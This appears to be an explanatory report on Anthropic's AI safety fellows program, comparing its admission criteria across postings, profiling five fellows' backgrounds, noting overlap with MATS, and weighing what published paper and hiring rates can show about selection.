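| Pilot, December 2024 | Earlier AI safety research | Experience in machine learning, software engineering or AI research; a top degree program or competition awards; open-source work; earlier research |
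| Safety, January 2026 deadline | Previous experience | Machine learning research projects; work with language models; experience in one of the program's research areas; open-source work |
| Security, January 2026 deadline | Previous experience | Penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into systems); reported software flaws or rewards for finding them; open-source work; machine learning research projects |

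A penetration tester who has never trained a model fits the security list better than the safety list. In the security posting, Anthropic also valued a history of doing the "dirty work" behind good results, which a candidate could show from almost any engineering job.

The current wording puts less weight on credentials. Anthropic says it cares "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials". An unofficial copy of the program page for the May and July 2026 cohorts describes that ability as knowing Python, making progress on ambiguous problems, learning quickly, debugging well and finishing projects despite uncertainty.

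None of these abilities is a credential, but applicants have to demonstrate them, and they show research ability mainly through the application and references. A physicist who has never trained a model may have all of these abilities, but an applicant whose referee has watched them finish a machine learning project will find it easier to prove that they do.

### Five fellows with public backgrounds

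The professional backgrounds of at least five fellows are public. Four worked on two well-known projects from the pilot. Alex Cloud and Minh Le led the subliminal learning study, and Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built a software library for tracing the internal steps a model takes to produce a particular output. The fifth, Alex Remedios, joined a later cohort.

There is good evidence that all five were fellows. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) names Hanna and Piotrowski as fellows. In the January 2026 safety posting, Anthropic listed Cloud and Le under past fellows' projects, separately from their mentors. Cloud and Le's paper came out in July 2025, before the second cohort started, so they must have been in the pilot. On an undated personal website, Remedios reports being a current fellow.

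| Fellow | Background before the fellowship | Earlier AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Cloud | Doctorate in statistics; reinforcement learning research at Riot Games and Amazon | Yes |
| Minh Le | Independent researcher | Unclear |
| Michael Hanna | Doctoral student in computational linguistics | Yes |
| Mateusz Piotrowski | Researcher at MATS | Yes |
| Alex Remedios | Software engineer | Probably |

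**Michael Hanna** had nearly every strength on the 2024 list. A CV Hanna posted in March 2025 lists two master's degrees, several academic honors and 12 papers. In early 2023 Hanna spent two months at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, learning to work out how language models compute their answers. That led to a paper on how the model GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons. In 2024 OpenAI funded more of Hanna's research in this area. The Anthropic project continued this line of work, so Hanna wasn't new to the field or the topic. Hanna was also still a student, although Anthropic had aimed the pilot at mid-career professionals.

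**Mateusz Piotrowski** came from MATS. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues trained small models on artificial data and predicted from theory what patterns would form inside them. According to ML Anthology's *Piotrowski, Mateusz*, an earlier version appeared at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Piotrowski therefore had relevant research to show before or around the pilot's January 2025 deadline.

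Alex Cloud had changed careers, but had already moved into safety research before the pilot began. Cloud's MATS profile lists applied research at a games company and at Amazon, after a doctorate at North Carolina State University. Cloud's dblp bibliography includes a 2024 paper on gradient routing, a way of controlling which parts of a model learn from which data.

**Alex Remedios** also changed careers, from software engineering. Remedios worked on a video game at Lionhead Studios, worked at Amazon's Prime Video and the technology company Improbable, and then ran a small consultancy that built computing clusters for machine learning teams. Remedios next joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where Remedios tests what advanced models can do. Remedios mentions no degree or research papers. The order of the jobs suggests the institute came before the fellowship, but the website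 gives no dates.

Minh Le is the closest to an outsider. According to the notes to a podcast interview, *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le*, Le went from independent researcher to Anthropic fellow to full-time Anthropic employee. This is evidence that an applicant does not need a university or company post. The notes do not give the subject of Le's independent research, so it is unclear whether Le was new to machine learning.

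At least three of the five had done machine learning research. At least three had done AI safety work, or probably four counting Remedios. One had a doctorate and another was working on one. Anthropic's claim about PhDs looks right, since Remedios apparently got in without one, but none of the five clearly supports its claim about machine learning experience.

The two career changers are the most useful examples for people in other jobs. Cloud had already moved into safety work before the fellowship, and Remedios probably had too. An engineer who wants to follow the same route could first do a smaller safety project or take a job testing models.

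### Fellows shared with MATS

Some projects involve people from both Anthropic's program and MATS, which makes it harder to tell who was a fellow of which. For example, Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and colleagues studied how well AI agents could exploit flaws in smart contracts. Their paper lists Xiao and Killian jointly under "MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program", but MATS's page for the study names only Xiao as a MATS fellow. Killian was therefore probably in Anthropic's program, while Xiao may have been in both or only in MATS.

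Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues built Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test how other models behave, and tried it on 14 leading models. Anthropic counts Petri among its fellows' published work, and MATS names one of the authors, Isha Gupta, as its own fellow. Here too, Anthropic does not say which of the eight authors were in its program.

The overlap also means that both programs can count the same paper as a success, so adding up their publications would overstate their combined output.

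### Why these five are probably not typical

The four pilot fellows made up 40% of their cohort if it had 10 members, or about a quarter if it had 15. But the whole pilot cohort was less than a tenth of the more than 200 people who have now taken part. Anthropic chose the pilot fellows under the 2024 criteria, which gave more weight to credentials than the current page does, so their backgrounds cannot show whether Anthropic has become more open since.

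The sample also favors people who did well. Cloud and Le both went on to work at Anthropic, and Piotrowski probably did too. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists Piotrowski's affiliation as Anthropic and Hanna's as the University of Amsterdam. That would mean three of the four joined Anthropic, compared with "over 40%" of the whole first cohort, according to Anthropic.

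There are two likely reasons. Anthropic promotes its most successful projects, so the fellows who worked on them are easier to find than those whose projects failed. Experienced researchers are also more likely to have a website, a CV and a list of papers. A physicist who joined with no publications and never finished a paper would leave almost no public trace, so newcomers could be fairly common in the program and still be missing from this sample.

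### What critics say

Some outsiders see the program as meant for people who are already well prepared. In September 2026, an author on the Effective Altruism Forum sorted AI safety programs into a grid with four levels of readiness and put Anthropic's in the top one, with MATS and OpenAI's safety fellowship. This is weak evidence about admissions, since the author used Claude to help fill in the grid and acknowledged that the placements were partly based on feel.

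The ranking is also compatible with what Anthropic says, because a program can admit people who are new to AI safety and still suit only very strong engineers and researchers. The 2024 criteria described almost exactly this kind of program.

Another forum author, a former MATS fellow, asked fellowships in general to publish more about the people they admit, including their education, technical background and earlier fellowships. The author worried that good candidates don't apply when they greatly underestimate their chances. This information would also save time for people with little chance by discouraging them from applying.

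Anthropic says that successful fellows have come from "physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity, and other quantitative backgrounds". It does not say how many came from each, or what they did between leaving their old field and applying. A former physicist, for example, might have spent two years on machine learning first. Anthropic also does not give the figure that would help newcomers most, which is the share of fellows who had done no machine learning or safety research before they applied.

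### Publication and hiring rates

Anthropic does publish figures on what fellows achieve, but the wording has changed in ways that matter.

| Source | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Program page, May and July 2026 cohorts | "In our first cohort, over 80% of fellows produced papers" | "Over 40% of the fellows subsequently joined Anthropic full-time" |
| Safety posting, January 2026 deadline | Over 80%, "in our previous cohorts" | "over 40% of fellows received a full-time offer" |
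| Program page, January 2027 cohort | "Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship" | Over 35% "from past cohorts" joined |
| Anthropic Institute posting, January 2027 cohort | Over 80%, "in one of our earlier cohorts" | Not compared here |

The first row comes from a job board's copy of Anthropic's text. The 80% figure probably describes only the pilot. Anthropic said so directly in the first version and now ties the figure to a single earlier cohort. If the pilot had 10 to 15 fellows, "over 80%" means at least 9 out of 10 or 13 out of 15. One or two more unfinished papers could have brought the figure below 80%.

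The hiring figures for the pilot also differ. In one place Anthropic says that over 40% joined, and in the other that over 40% received an offer. Both can be true, but people can turn offers down. The newer figure of over 35% is more useful to an applicant who hopes to work at Anthropic, because it covers more people.

The publication rate may be lower for later fellows because they have had less time to publish, or because "published work" is a stricter test than "produced papers". Quality may also have fallen as the program grew. Separate figures for each cohort, measured a year after it ended, would help distinguish these explanations.

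### Why the rates cannot show that selection works

Rates would be high if Anthropic chose the right people, but also if the program trained fellows well or if they would have succeeded without it. Fellows have a mentor at Anthropic and a large computing budget, which would help almost any capable researcher finish a paper. Anthropic also gets to know its fellows over several months, which gives them an advantage over outside candidates for the same jobs.

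A comparison with rejected applicants would give a better estimate of the program's effect on fellows' careers. If 35 of 100 fellows have full-time safety jobs after 18 months, and 30 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed out do too, the program made little difference. If only 5 of those applicants do, it probably made a large difference. Anthropic has not published the figure for rejected applicants.

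Few programs have good evidence of this kind. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, checked what 17 programs had published, including Anthropic's. None had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters points to MATS's survey of former fellows, in which 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field on their own.

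Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off. The two groups should be about equally able, so a later difference between them would mostly reflect the program. The main outcome would be whether applicants work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which researchers can often check from public profiles. Cohorts are small, so several programs would probably have to pool their data. They would also need a legal basis for using old applications.

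This design tests the training better than the selection. Applicants near the cut-off are similar by design, so the result provides little evidence on whether Anthropic was right to reject people with much lower scores. To test selection, Anthropic would have to check whether its early judgments predict how well people do later, ideally including some people it would normally have rejected.

Some evidence suggests that such judgments are unreliable. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating barely changed on a ten-point scale, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This was one person's assessment and was not about Anthropic's applicants, but it is a reason to doubt fine distinctions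 between candidates.

Not everyone thinks a stricter study is worthwhile. In the comments, a MATS representative replied that the program mainly aims to get strong people into safety careers quickly, even if many would have entered them anyway. The representative also opposed choosing fellows partly at random, because weaker cohorts would be a serious loss if advanced AI is only a few years away. That objection does not apply to a study of past applicants, which would leave admissions unchanged.

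Anthropic could start with people it rejected after the research discussion. Those who had already passed the coding tests and reference checks are probably the most similar to the fellows. If their research elsewhere is now as good as the fellows', Anthropic would have reason to doubt how much the discussion adds.
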